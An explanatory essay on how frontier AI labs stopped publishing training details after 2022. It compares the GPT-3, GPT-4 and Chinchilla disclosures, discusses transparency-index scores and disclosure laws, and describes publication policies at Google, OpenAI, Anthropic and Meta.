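# Declining publication by frontier AI labs and what it reveals about their internal progress

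## What AI labs used to publish and what a paper shows an outsider

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Several of them once published papers on their most important models that described the design, data and training settings, often including the number of arithmetic operations. Since about 2022 they have withheld most of these details, though they still release some research, safety documents and progress figures. Outsiders therefore have less evidence of how fast a lab's methods are improving, and it is unclear how much they can infer from what the labs still publish or from what they withhold.

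### How developers build a language model

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the average prediction error per token on text outside the training set (lower is better). The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model reasons and behaves. They include reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal to make the answers the developer wants more likely.

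The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the model, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how information passes between them. Training data means both the text and the proportions in which the developer mixes sources. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same computation. A lab that matches last year's model using half the chips has made algorithmic progress, but if it gets a better model after buying twice as many chips, the extra chips alone may explain the improvement.

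### Who checks what

News reports often call anything a lab releases "a paper", but the documents differ a good deal in how much scrutiny they receive.

| Document | Who checks it | What it normally contains |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed conference paper | Researchers in the field, who can ask for changes or reject it | Method, experiments, comparisons with earlier work, often an appendix of settings |
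| Preprint | Nobody independent, apart from light screening by the hosting server | Usually the same as a conference paper, but earlier |
| Technical report | The developer | Anything from a full recipe to a list of scores |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with contributions from outside testers | Capabilities, risks and safeguards, with little on how the developer built the model |
| Company blog post | The developer | Headline results, demonstrations, product details |

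In May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that research counts as science only if it is correct and reproducible, and that this requires a sufficiently detailed publication that reviewers have checked (quoted in Houssard 2025, *Towards Industrial Convergence*). Peer review alone does not establish that a result is correct and reproducible, because reviewers can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported experiments but rarely repeat an expensive training run.

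### The Transformer paper, 2017

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the architecture on which most later language models rest. They worked mainly at Google and their immediate problem was machine translation. The leading systems processed a sentence position by position, each step waiting for the one before, so extra chips could do little to speed up training on any one sentence. The Transformer compares all positions at once. For each position it computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query with every key, scales the results, converts them into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to average the values:

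Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key.

A rival could reuse practically all of the work in "Attention Is All You Need". The paper gave the number of layers (six in the encoder, which takes in the source sentence, and six in the decoder, which produces the translation), the width of each layer, the optimiser's constants, the learning-rate formula and the regularisation settings. The training data were standard public sets, including about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, and the paper linked to the code. It also reported choices that made little difference, which saves a competitor some experiments. For example, two ways of encoding word order gave nearly identical results. OpenAI soon built on the design with its first GPT model, a 12-layer Transformer decoder according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

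For an outsider, the useful part of "Attention Is All You Need" is a table comparing the new model with its predecessors on translation quality (BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations) and training compute. On English–German, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The best earlier system, an ensemble of several models, scored 26.36 using 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much computation. Readers can check the compute estimate because the paper gives the three numbers that were multiplied to produce it: training time, number of chips and assumed speed per chip.

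The English–French results show the risk of relying on one such ratio, because the same small model scored 38.1 there, below every earlier system in the comparison. Outsiders can also see that the paper reports the larger Transformer's score inconsistently, as 41.8 in the abstract and the table but 41.0 in the running text. Only 41.8 would beat the best earlier ensemble, which scored 41.29.

### The GPT-3 paper, 2020

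*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 used the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2, except for a change in the attention pattern, so most of what was new was the scale and the data.

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", gave details other labs could reuse, including layer counts, widths, batch sizes and learning rates for eight models from 125 million parameters upward. It described the training data in nearly as much detail. OpenAI took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut it to 570 gigabytes with a classifier that favoured pages resembling higher-quality collections. It removed near-duplicates and then sampled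 trusted sources more often than their size would imply, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but through less than half of the filtered web text. The paper already left out some information about the data, though. It identified two book collections, totalling 67 billion tokens and about 16% of the training mix, only as Books1 and Books2 and described them only as internet-based, so a competitor could copy the proportions but wouldn't know which books to get.

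An observer could work out the training compute from first principles. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass, which calculates the corrections, brings the total to about three times that, so six operations in all. Training compute is then roughly

C ≈ 6ND

for N parameters and D tokens. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens this gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, the figure in the paper, and some 14,000 times the compute of the larger Transformer three years earlier.

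Brown and colleagues also plotted loss against compute across their models and found a power law that held with only small deviations over two more orders of magnitude than earlier work had covered. A curve like this gives an observer a baseline. If a later model's loss falls well below the curve at the same compute, better methods or data probably explain the difference, provided both models were measured on comparable text. The paper also disclosed an embarrassing bug that had left some benchmark questions in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team flagged or dropped the results they thought the bug had inflated.

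Outsiders soon used these numbers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) adapted OpenAI's chart of accuracy against model size to show the effect of scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared GPT-3's parameters and data with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of text. It also described GPT-3 as one of the largest "publicly-disclosed" models, a careful qualification because nobody outside the labs could rule out a larger undisclosed one.

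### The Chinchilla paper, 2022

Competitors copied the training setup described in the GPT-3 paper as well as the model's architecture. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that many developers had followed GPT-3 in using about 300 billion tokens, even for much larger models. This practice reflected an earlier scaling rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GPT-3. For ten times the compute, the rule favoured a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data.

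Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, suspected that the rule was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and one of their three analyses fitted the final loss to the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Minimising L with 6ND fixed at a budget C gives a best model size that grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The fit gave a value of 0.46 for a, and the other two analyses gave 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.73 under Kaplan's rule. Because all three estimates are close to 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

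DeepMind then tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as its existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

The paper gave rivals a rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, without their having to pay for 400 training runs. It also gave Chinchilla's layer count, optimiser, learning rate and data mixture. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still compares well-known models against the rule, but notes that many developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter because these models are cheaper to run.

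The paper gave outsiders a nearly controlled comparison. Someone who tracked only DeepMind's hardware would have seen two training runs of equal size and had no reason to expect different results. But DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the data proportions, so the scaling rule does not account for the whole 7.6-point difference. The comparison also rests on only two large-scale runs. Readers know about these other changes because the paper lists them.

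All three papers started as preprints and were later published at NeurIPS, one of the field's main peer-reviewed conferences. The Chinchilla paper changed its title between the two versions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a re-examination of the result, cites the NeurIPS version as *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*. A count of DeepMind's papers that missed this change would include the paper twice.

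None of the three papers contains much about post-training, which matters more now than it did then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains to techniques that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same report, describes a growing focus on post-training. A lab that published a paper like Chinchilla today would therefore reveal a smaller part of its work than DeepMind did in 2022.

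### Why companies published at all

By the early 2020s, companies dominated AI research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this dominance in a 2023 study in *Science*. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* gives their main figures: roughly 70% of people with a new PhD in AI went to work in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier, and companies produced 96% of the largest models and 91% of the leading results on standard benchmarks. Companies published research as they gained this lead, and papers with an industry co-author had become much more common since 2000.

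The most straightforward reason companies published was recruitment. They wanted people from universities, where careers depend on publication, and an employer that forbade it would have been asking recruits to give up their standing among their peers. Houssard's review of the literature describes corporate labs that imitated the academic environment, took part in conferences and attracted senior academics. Individual credit mattered too. A footnote to the Transformer paper lists who proposed which idea, and Brown and colleagues used a full page to list who did what. Companies also gained recognition, since AI articles with company involvement receive about twice as many citations as others, according to work cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023).

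Companies also gained knowledge by publishing. Houssard cites research on how close ties with academia help firms keep their technology current, and Brown and colleagues wrote that they hoped to stimulate outside study of few-shot learning. The correction of Kaplan's rule is perhaps the best example of this, although it came from a competitor rather than a university. These explanations are somewhat uncertain, because sociologists infer a company's motives largely from its behaviour, and a hope stated in a paper is weak evidence of why managers approved its release.

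### Method disclosure and result disclosure

The three papers are examples of method disclosure, which gives enough detail about a technique for others to use or test it. Result disclosure reports what a model achieved but not how the developer made it. If DeepMind had announced only that a model a quarter of Gopher's size scored 67.6% on MMLU, rivals would have learned that such a gain was possible, and observers would have learned that DeepMind had made one. Neither group could have told whether the gain came from a scaling rule, better data or more compute. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which gave exam scores but not the model's size, is close to pure result disclosure. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on which kind of disclosure a developer makes, because they need performance and compute figures for the same model.

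Chips, spending and power use measure a lab's inputs, not its methods.

Even a paper that fully describes its method may report only some of the experiments behind it. The Transformer paper credits one author in a footnote with evaluating "countless model variants", but its table of variations lists twenty. The paper also reports that the larger Transformer trained for 3.5 days, but not when that training took place or how long Google had known the result before publishing it. Outside observers may even disagree about when a model was released. The AI Index dates OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the preprint.

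The public record shows a lab's internal work only after the lab has chosen what to release and when. A run of strong papers may describe current methods or ones that the lab has already replaced. If the lab stops publishing, it may have run out of results worth publishing, or it may have some that it prefers to keep private.

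## What reports on new models stopped saying after 2022

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, that it would publish less. It counted publishing most of its research among the public goods it provided, but expected that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. OpenAI was still a nonprofit at the time, and the passage doesn't mention competition, which the company later gave as a reason for publishing less.

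The first case came in February 2019, when OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. While it withheld the full model, it disclosed the design, which had 48 layers, each 1,600 units wide. It said less about the training text, a collection of 8 million web pages called WebText. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, criticises the thin documentation of WebText's sources and filters. Still, a lab with enough chips could have trained something close to GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model.

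In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on how it had built GPT-3, but it let customers use the model only through its own servers.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI made GPT-4 available to customers in March 2023, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes its method in only a few lines. OpenAI pretrained a Transformer-style model on public and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers as the reward signal. The report omits the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the details of training. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

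The report does contain one substantial technical result. OpenAI wanted to know how good GPT-4 would be before it had paid for the whole training run, so it trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted their final loss to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute.

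OpenAI plotted these results without showing the absolute amount of compute. The horizontal axis sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and shows every other model's as a fraction of it. Rescaling C this way changes the constant a but not b or c, so a reader can estimate how steeply the error falls with compute but not how many operations GPT-4 took. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own internal code, which no other lab has. An outsider therefore can't compare GPT-4 with the curve in the GPT-3 paper to check whether its loss falls below that curve. The result is good evidence that OpenAI could forecast its own training runs, but almost no evidence about whether its methods had become more efficient.

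Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU, an exam-style test, using the same amount of compute, so readers could credit its higher score to better methods. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the test, up from GPT-3.5's 70.0%, but without a compute figure for GPT-4, readers couldn't tell how much of the 16-point gain came from better methods.

OpenAI still reported some awkward facts about GPT-4's training data where they affected its test scores. It had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in the pretraining data. It had also accidentally included portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. OpenAI found that human feedback had little effect on average exam performance, which suggests that the exam results came mainly from pretraining. It planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing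 competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

When a developer stops publishing figures, others tend to substitute those from its earlier models. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* describes the architecture of GPT-3.5 as undisclosed but, in the same line, gives it 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Brown and colleagues published those values for GPT-3. GPT-3.5 may well share them, but a reader could easily mistake the assumption for a disclosure.

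### Sutskever's defence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, defended keeping GPT-4 closed in an interview with The Verge the day after its launch. In the excerpt reproduced on downes.ca, he said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and he expected everyone to see this within a few years. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports that he put staying ahead of competitors first among the reasons for the decision.

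He gave a fuller account in a talk that Stanford's entrepreneurship centre excerpted that April. According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he accepted that open models keep power from being concentrated among the people who build them. He thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful models in the future, but he also said that current capability was "not that high". If so, the danger of misuse can't explain much of the secrecy around GPT-4 itself. OpenAI's best defence is probably that a lab cannot take back what it has published, and that becoming secretive is easier before it has a dangerous model than at the moment it gets one.

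Sutskever's argument also concerns open-sourcing, which normally means releasing the trained parameters or the code. It's a weaker argument for withholding the parameter count or the amount of training compute, since neither gives anyone a working model.

OpenAI's leaders had still not settled the matter by early 2025, when a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, about releasing model weights (the trained parameters). Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and changing course was not the highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). He too was talking about weights rather than methods.

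### Item by item, 2020 to 2025

The most systematic evidence on later models comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other American universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the flagship models of thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover how the company built the model, including its data, compute, training methods and cost; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens once people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could contest their scores or publish more information,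 which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The thirteen flagship models included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. The table below compares what their developers disclosed with what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 | o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld | Withheld |
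| Architecture | Layers, widths, attention heads, context length | "Transformer-style" | No detailed description |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs | Withheld | Withheld |
| Data sources | Named, but two book collections only vaguely | "Public" and "licensed", with no names | Partial: 1 of 12 points for o3, 3 for Claude 4, 4 for Gemini 2.5 |
| Data size and mixture | Tokens and sampling weight for each source | Withheld | Withheld |
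| Training method | Batch sizes, learning rates and other settings | Two stages named | Partial at best; no points for Claude 4 |
| Training code | Not released | Not released | Not released |
| Risk evaluations | Discussion and tests of misuse and bias | System card, with testing by outside experts | Published at release for o3 and Claude 4 |

The entries for 2025 rest mostly on the index, in which a disclosure earns a point only if it meets a written standard, so a developer can reveal part of an item and still score nothing. The results are fairly clear for compute and data. Of the thirteen companies, only IBM and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Five companies, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, gave the size of their training data. Nine named the company that supplied their computing power, but OpenAI and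 Anthropic did not.

Most of the details that labs stopped reporting were already missing from the GPT-4 report. A reader who looked only at OpenAI's successors to GPT-3 would date the change to that report alone. Training code is an exception because OpenAI had not released it for GPT-3 either, whereas the 2017 Transformer paper linked to its code.

Meanwhile, labs published more safety information. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic each 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on measures to reduce them, but zero on compute and on the properties of their training data. OpenAI had predicted roughly this shift from technical to safety publishing in its charter, although competition would have produced much the same pattern.

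A company's total score is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals about its methods. Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, above OpenAI and Google, but it earned only 3 of those points on the 34 upstream indicators, all for how it acquired data. Most of the other indicators cover things like a clear policy on acceptable use, a way to report vulnerabilities or a list of the risks the company considered. These are useful to customers and regulators, but they don't help anyone estimate algorithmic progress.

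### How far transparency fell

The index has appeared three times. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced it to track whether the industry becomes more or less transparent over time. Judging by the averages, the answer seems simple.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
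| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |

Much of the movement comes from changes in the measurement. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often so that vague answers would earn fewer points. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

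The group of companies changed too. Alibaba (26 points), DeepSeek (32), xAI and Midjourney (14 each) entered the index in 2025, and all scored below the average. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, and the apparent fall since 2024 would have been roughly half as large.

Companies also took less part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own results page, records that 74% of the companies the team contacted had agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. This matters because a report is itself a chance to disclose. In 2024 companies used their reports to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and this accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 the index team had to assemble the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, both of which had written their own the year before. Disclosures are easy to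 miss, too. The team built a search program on Claude 4 to look through the same public material, and for each company it turned up information on 8 to 17 indicators that the human researchers had overlooked. (It missed things on 4 to 16 indicators that the humans had found.)

Direct reversals are better evidence because they don't depend on how the points are added up. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, but gave no figure in 2025. About half of the companies described their training stages and objectives in 2025, fewer than in earlier editions, though the team had barely changed those indicators. OpenAI's total fell 14 points to 35 and Google's fell 6 points to 41, but with so many new questions, it's hard to know how much of either drop reflects a decision to say less.

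Google also released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after the model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the index's authors. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

Wan and colleagues argue that transparency is mainly a matter of choice, since companies in the same market differ so widely. IBM earned all 34 upstream points and Mistral none. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose its methods and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier labs. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a rival gains much less from learning how to build a model of that size than from learning how to build Gemini. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders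 estimate took the most compute.

### Meta after Llama 3

Meta kept disclosing details about its models for longer than the other large developers. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (February 2024) called it "the lone outlier" because it still made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 later that year gave the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the training compute.

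Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the generation before its Muse models, and its index score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

Even so, outsiders can learn more about how Llama 4 was built than about how Claude 4 was, although Llama 4 scored 15 points lower overall. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can inspect its architecture and count its parameters. Meta also disclosed the size of the training data. With these two numbers, outsiders can estimate the training compute using the 6ND rule, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Without a technical report, however, they can't tell from the parameters alone why Meta made its design choices or which alternatives it tried, and this information often saves a competitor the most work.

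### Training code and missing numbers in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers more models in less depth. It uses a list of notable models hand-picked by the research organisation Epoch AI, for example because they advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and open-sourced the code of only four. In 2020, models with open-source code were about as common as models without any.

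Some of this shift comes from a change in who builds notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 in 2025, and universities produced one. University researchers have always had more reason to share code. The AI Index gives more direct evidence on the frontier labs, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive recent models.

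Stanford HAI warns that reported parameter counts probably understate how much models have grown, because the labs most likely to have larger models no longer report their size. The largest reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this may not mean that labs stopped building bigger models.

Training compute is easier to track because Epoch can often estimate it. Epoch can calculate the number of operations from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or count them directly from the architecture and the data. When it has neither kind of information, it estimates the compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores.

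That workaround is risky for measuring algorithmic progress because it assumes that the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models in the comparison. If a lab found a method that halved the compute needed for a given score, an estimate based on the score would be about twice the compute actually used, and it would not show the improvement.

### What the law requires developers to publish

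New laws require developers to publish more than they used to, but very little of it concerns methods. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The official template covers the main public datasets, the web domains that contributed the most text and the rough size of each type of data. This is more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's data, but it leaves out the filters and sampling weights, so a reader could not reconstruct the training mixture as they could from the GPT-3 paper.

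The EU's AI Act requires developers to document nearly everything that the GPT-4 report left out, including the architecture, number of parameters, training methods and compute. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it, so European regulators may learn much about a lab's methods that outside researchers don't know.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a model's parameter count, data mixture or training recipe. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on safety plans and incident reporting.

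Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher on the index than those that didn't, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to downstream matters such as usage policies.

### Protection or commercial secrecy

The argument for secrecy is easiest to make about a model's trained parameters. Albergotti quotes David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, who warns that sophisticated attackers can download an open model, disable its safety features and adapt it for abuse. GPT-4 launched only weeks after the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online, and a developer cannot recall a file that people have already copied.

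A description of how to train a model harms nobody directly, but it saves time and money for other developers, including reckless or hostile ones. The Chinchilla paper, for example, reported findings from more than 400 training runs that its readers did not have to repeat. A lab that fears a race to build dangerous systems therefore has a reason to keep such findings private, but so does a lab that only wants to stay ahead. Details that are useful to an adversary are usually useful to a competitor too, which is why critics find it hard to prove that a lab's safety language is a cover for business interests.

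The critics have some good evidence. OpenAI cited competition before safety when it explained the omissions in the GPT-4 report, and Sutskever reportedly did the same. Anthropic told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Albergotti also reports that top firms had begun asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. When he asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy". He names neither the company nor the executive, so the anecdote deserves less weight than what OpenAI and Anthropic said openly.

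Some of the withheld items, such as the sources of licensed data, would also be of little use to an attacker. Of the thirteen companies in the index, only IBM named these sources, although the press has reported widely on licensing deals between AI companies and publishers. Wan and colleagues suggest a legal motive, because copyright holders are suing several developers and a detailed list of training sources would help the plaintiffs. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial motive for withholding details about compute, since companies that have invested heavily in chips may regard their use as an advantage over rivals.

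Secrecy also hurts safety, because researchers who can't see a model's training data have a harder time judging where it will fail. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, told Albergotti that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations".

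Commercial and legal motives seem sufficient to explain most of what the labs withhold. Safety may well be a further motive, particularly for withholding trained parameters and methods that would help a less careful developer catch up. The motive affects what an outsider can infer from an omission. Hiding data sources from copyright lawyers reveals nothing about the quality of a lab's methods. If a lab hides a training technique from rivals, it presumably thinks the technique has some value, but the leading labs now leave out much the same items for every flagship model, whether or not the model contains anything new.

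## How labs decide which research to release

A lab can describe a new method in its report on a flagship model, or the researchers who developed the method can write a separate paper, as the Transformer's inventors did. A lab that no longer documents its flagship models may still approve such papers. Labs reveal little about how they decide what to release, so most of the evidence comes from journalists who spoke to unnamed staff.

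### From experiment to release

Suppose a researcher finds a change to pretraining that lowers log-perplexity in small models. Colleagues test it on larger ones, since some improvements shrink or disappear at scale. If it still works, they may build it into the next flagship model. By then the lab knows the method is useful, but nobody has written it up for outsiders. Writing a paper takes weeks that the researcher could spend on the model. A researcher who expects managers to refuse permission probably won't start one.

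If someone does write a draft, reviewers inside the lab can approve it, delay it, ask for cuts or block it. Cutting the data mixture and training settings can leave a paper that reports the result without disclosing the method, which still earns the researchers some credit. The finding may appear as a preprint and then a conference paper, or as a blog post that charts the results without explaining how to reproduce them. If it never appears, outsiders can't tell whether the method failed at scale or a reviewer stopped the paper.

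### Google's rules since 2023

Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, ran his department like a university for years and encouraged his staff to publish prolifically. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he told them to hold off on sharing their work outside Google, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

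Under the new policy, researchers could release a paper only after Google had a chance to build the findings into products. *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Fox Business' summary of the Post's report, attributes this account to people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change. One reason it gives is a concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. A paper released under this policy described something Google had already had time to use, though the company may have considered the idea and decided against it.

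In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its control over publication. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, says the aim was to keep rivals like OpenAI from capitalising on DeepMind's latest and most valuable work. Some papers were never published, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that researchers may not publish papers that reveal secrets about Gemini.

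DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Since neither practice protects a training method, managers apparently also consider how a paper will make the company look. Published comparisons between Gemini and its rivals may therefore leave out some that Gemini lost.

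Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with most of what the scientists said, because a researcher who waits six months can still publish. The accounts of seven scientists make it very likely that the embargo existed, but they are weaker evidence of how often managers used it, since each scientist would have seen only some of the decisions.

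### Practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI had 161 research papers in its online archive when Fox Business checked in the spring of 2023, shortly after the GPT-4 report. Its review of new papers has since frustrated at least one senior employee, Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's publication policies, but the constraints had become too much for him. Brundage worked on policy, so his complaint suggests that OpenAI reviews much more than papers on training methods.

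Anthropic has stated its rule more openly. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. Less than a year later, the company told Albergotti that the reason for this practice was competition. Both reasons may be true, and either would lead it to publish much the same papers. But the line between capabilities and safety research is blurry. Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research, although the technique also makes models more useful and so more commercially valuable.

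Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the situation as a problem for the whole field. He told Albergotti that without public funding for large-scale computing, a small group of actors would hold "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish".

In early 2024, Albergotti still described Meta as the exception, but in the autumn of 2025 the company tightened its review of research from FAIR, its fundamental research lab. Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, cite two people who said that FAIR's research would have to go through an additional review before publication. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* puts the number of sources at six and adds that in September LeCun considered stepping down, partly over another scientist's appointment.

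According to heise online's *FAIR*, the purpose was to have FAIR's scientists work more on products and less on publications that could help other companies. A Meta spokesperson denied this, saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". An extra review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without preventing publication, so the denial doesn't show whether the review reduced Meta's output. Former employees had already told Fortune (2025) that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta prioritized commercial AI teams. If so, Meta may publish less partly because it has fewer people doing publishable research.

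### Restrictions on staff and outside evaluators

Confidentiality agreements stop staff from getting around the review process by revealing a lab's methods, and non-disparagement clauses stop them from criticising the company even when they reveal no secrets.

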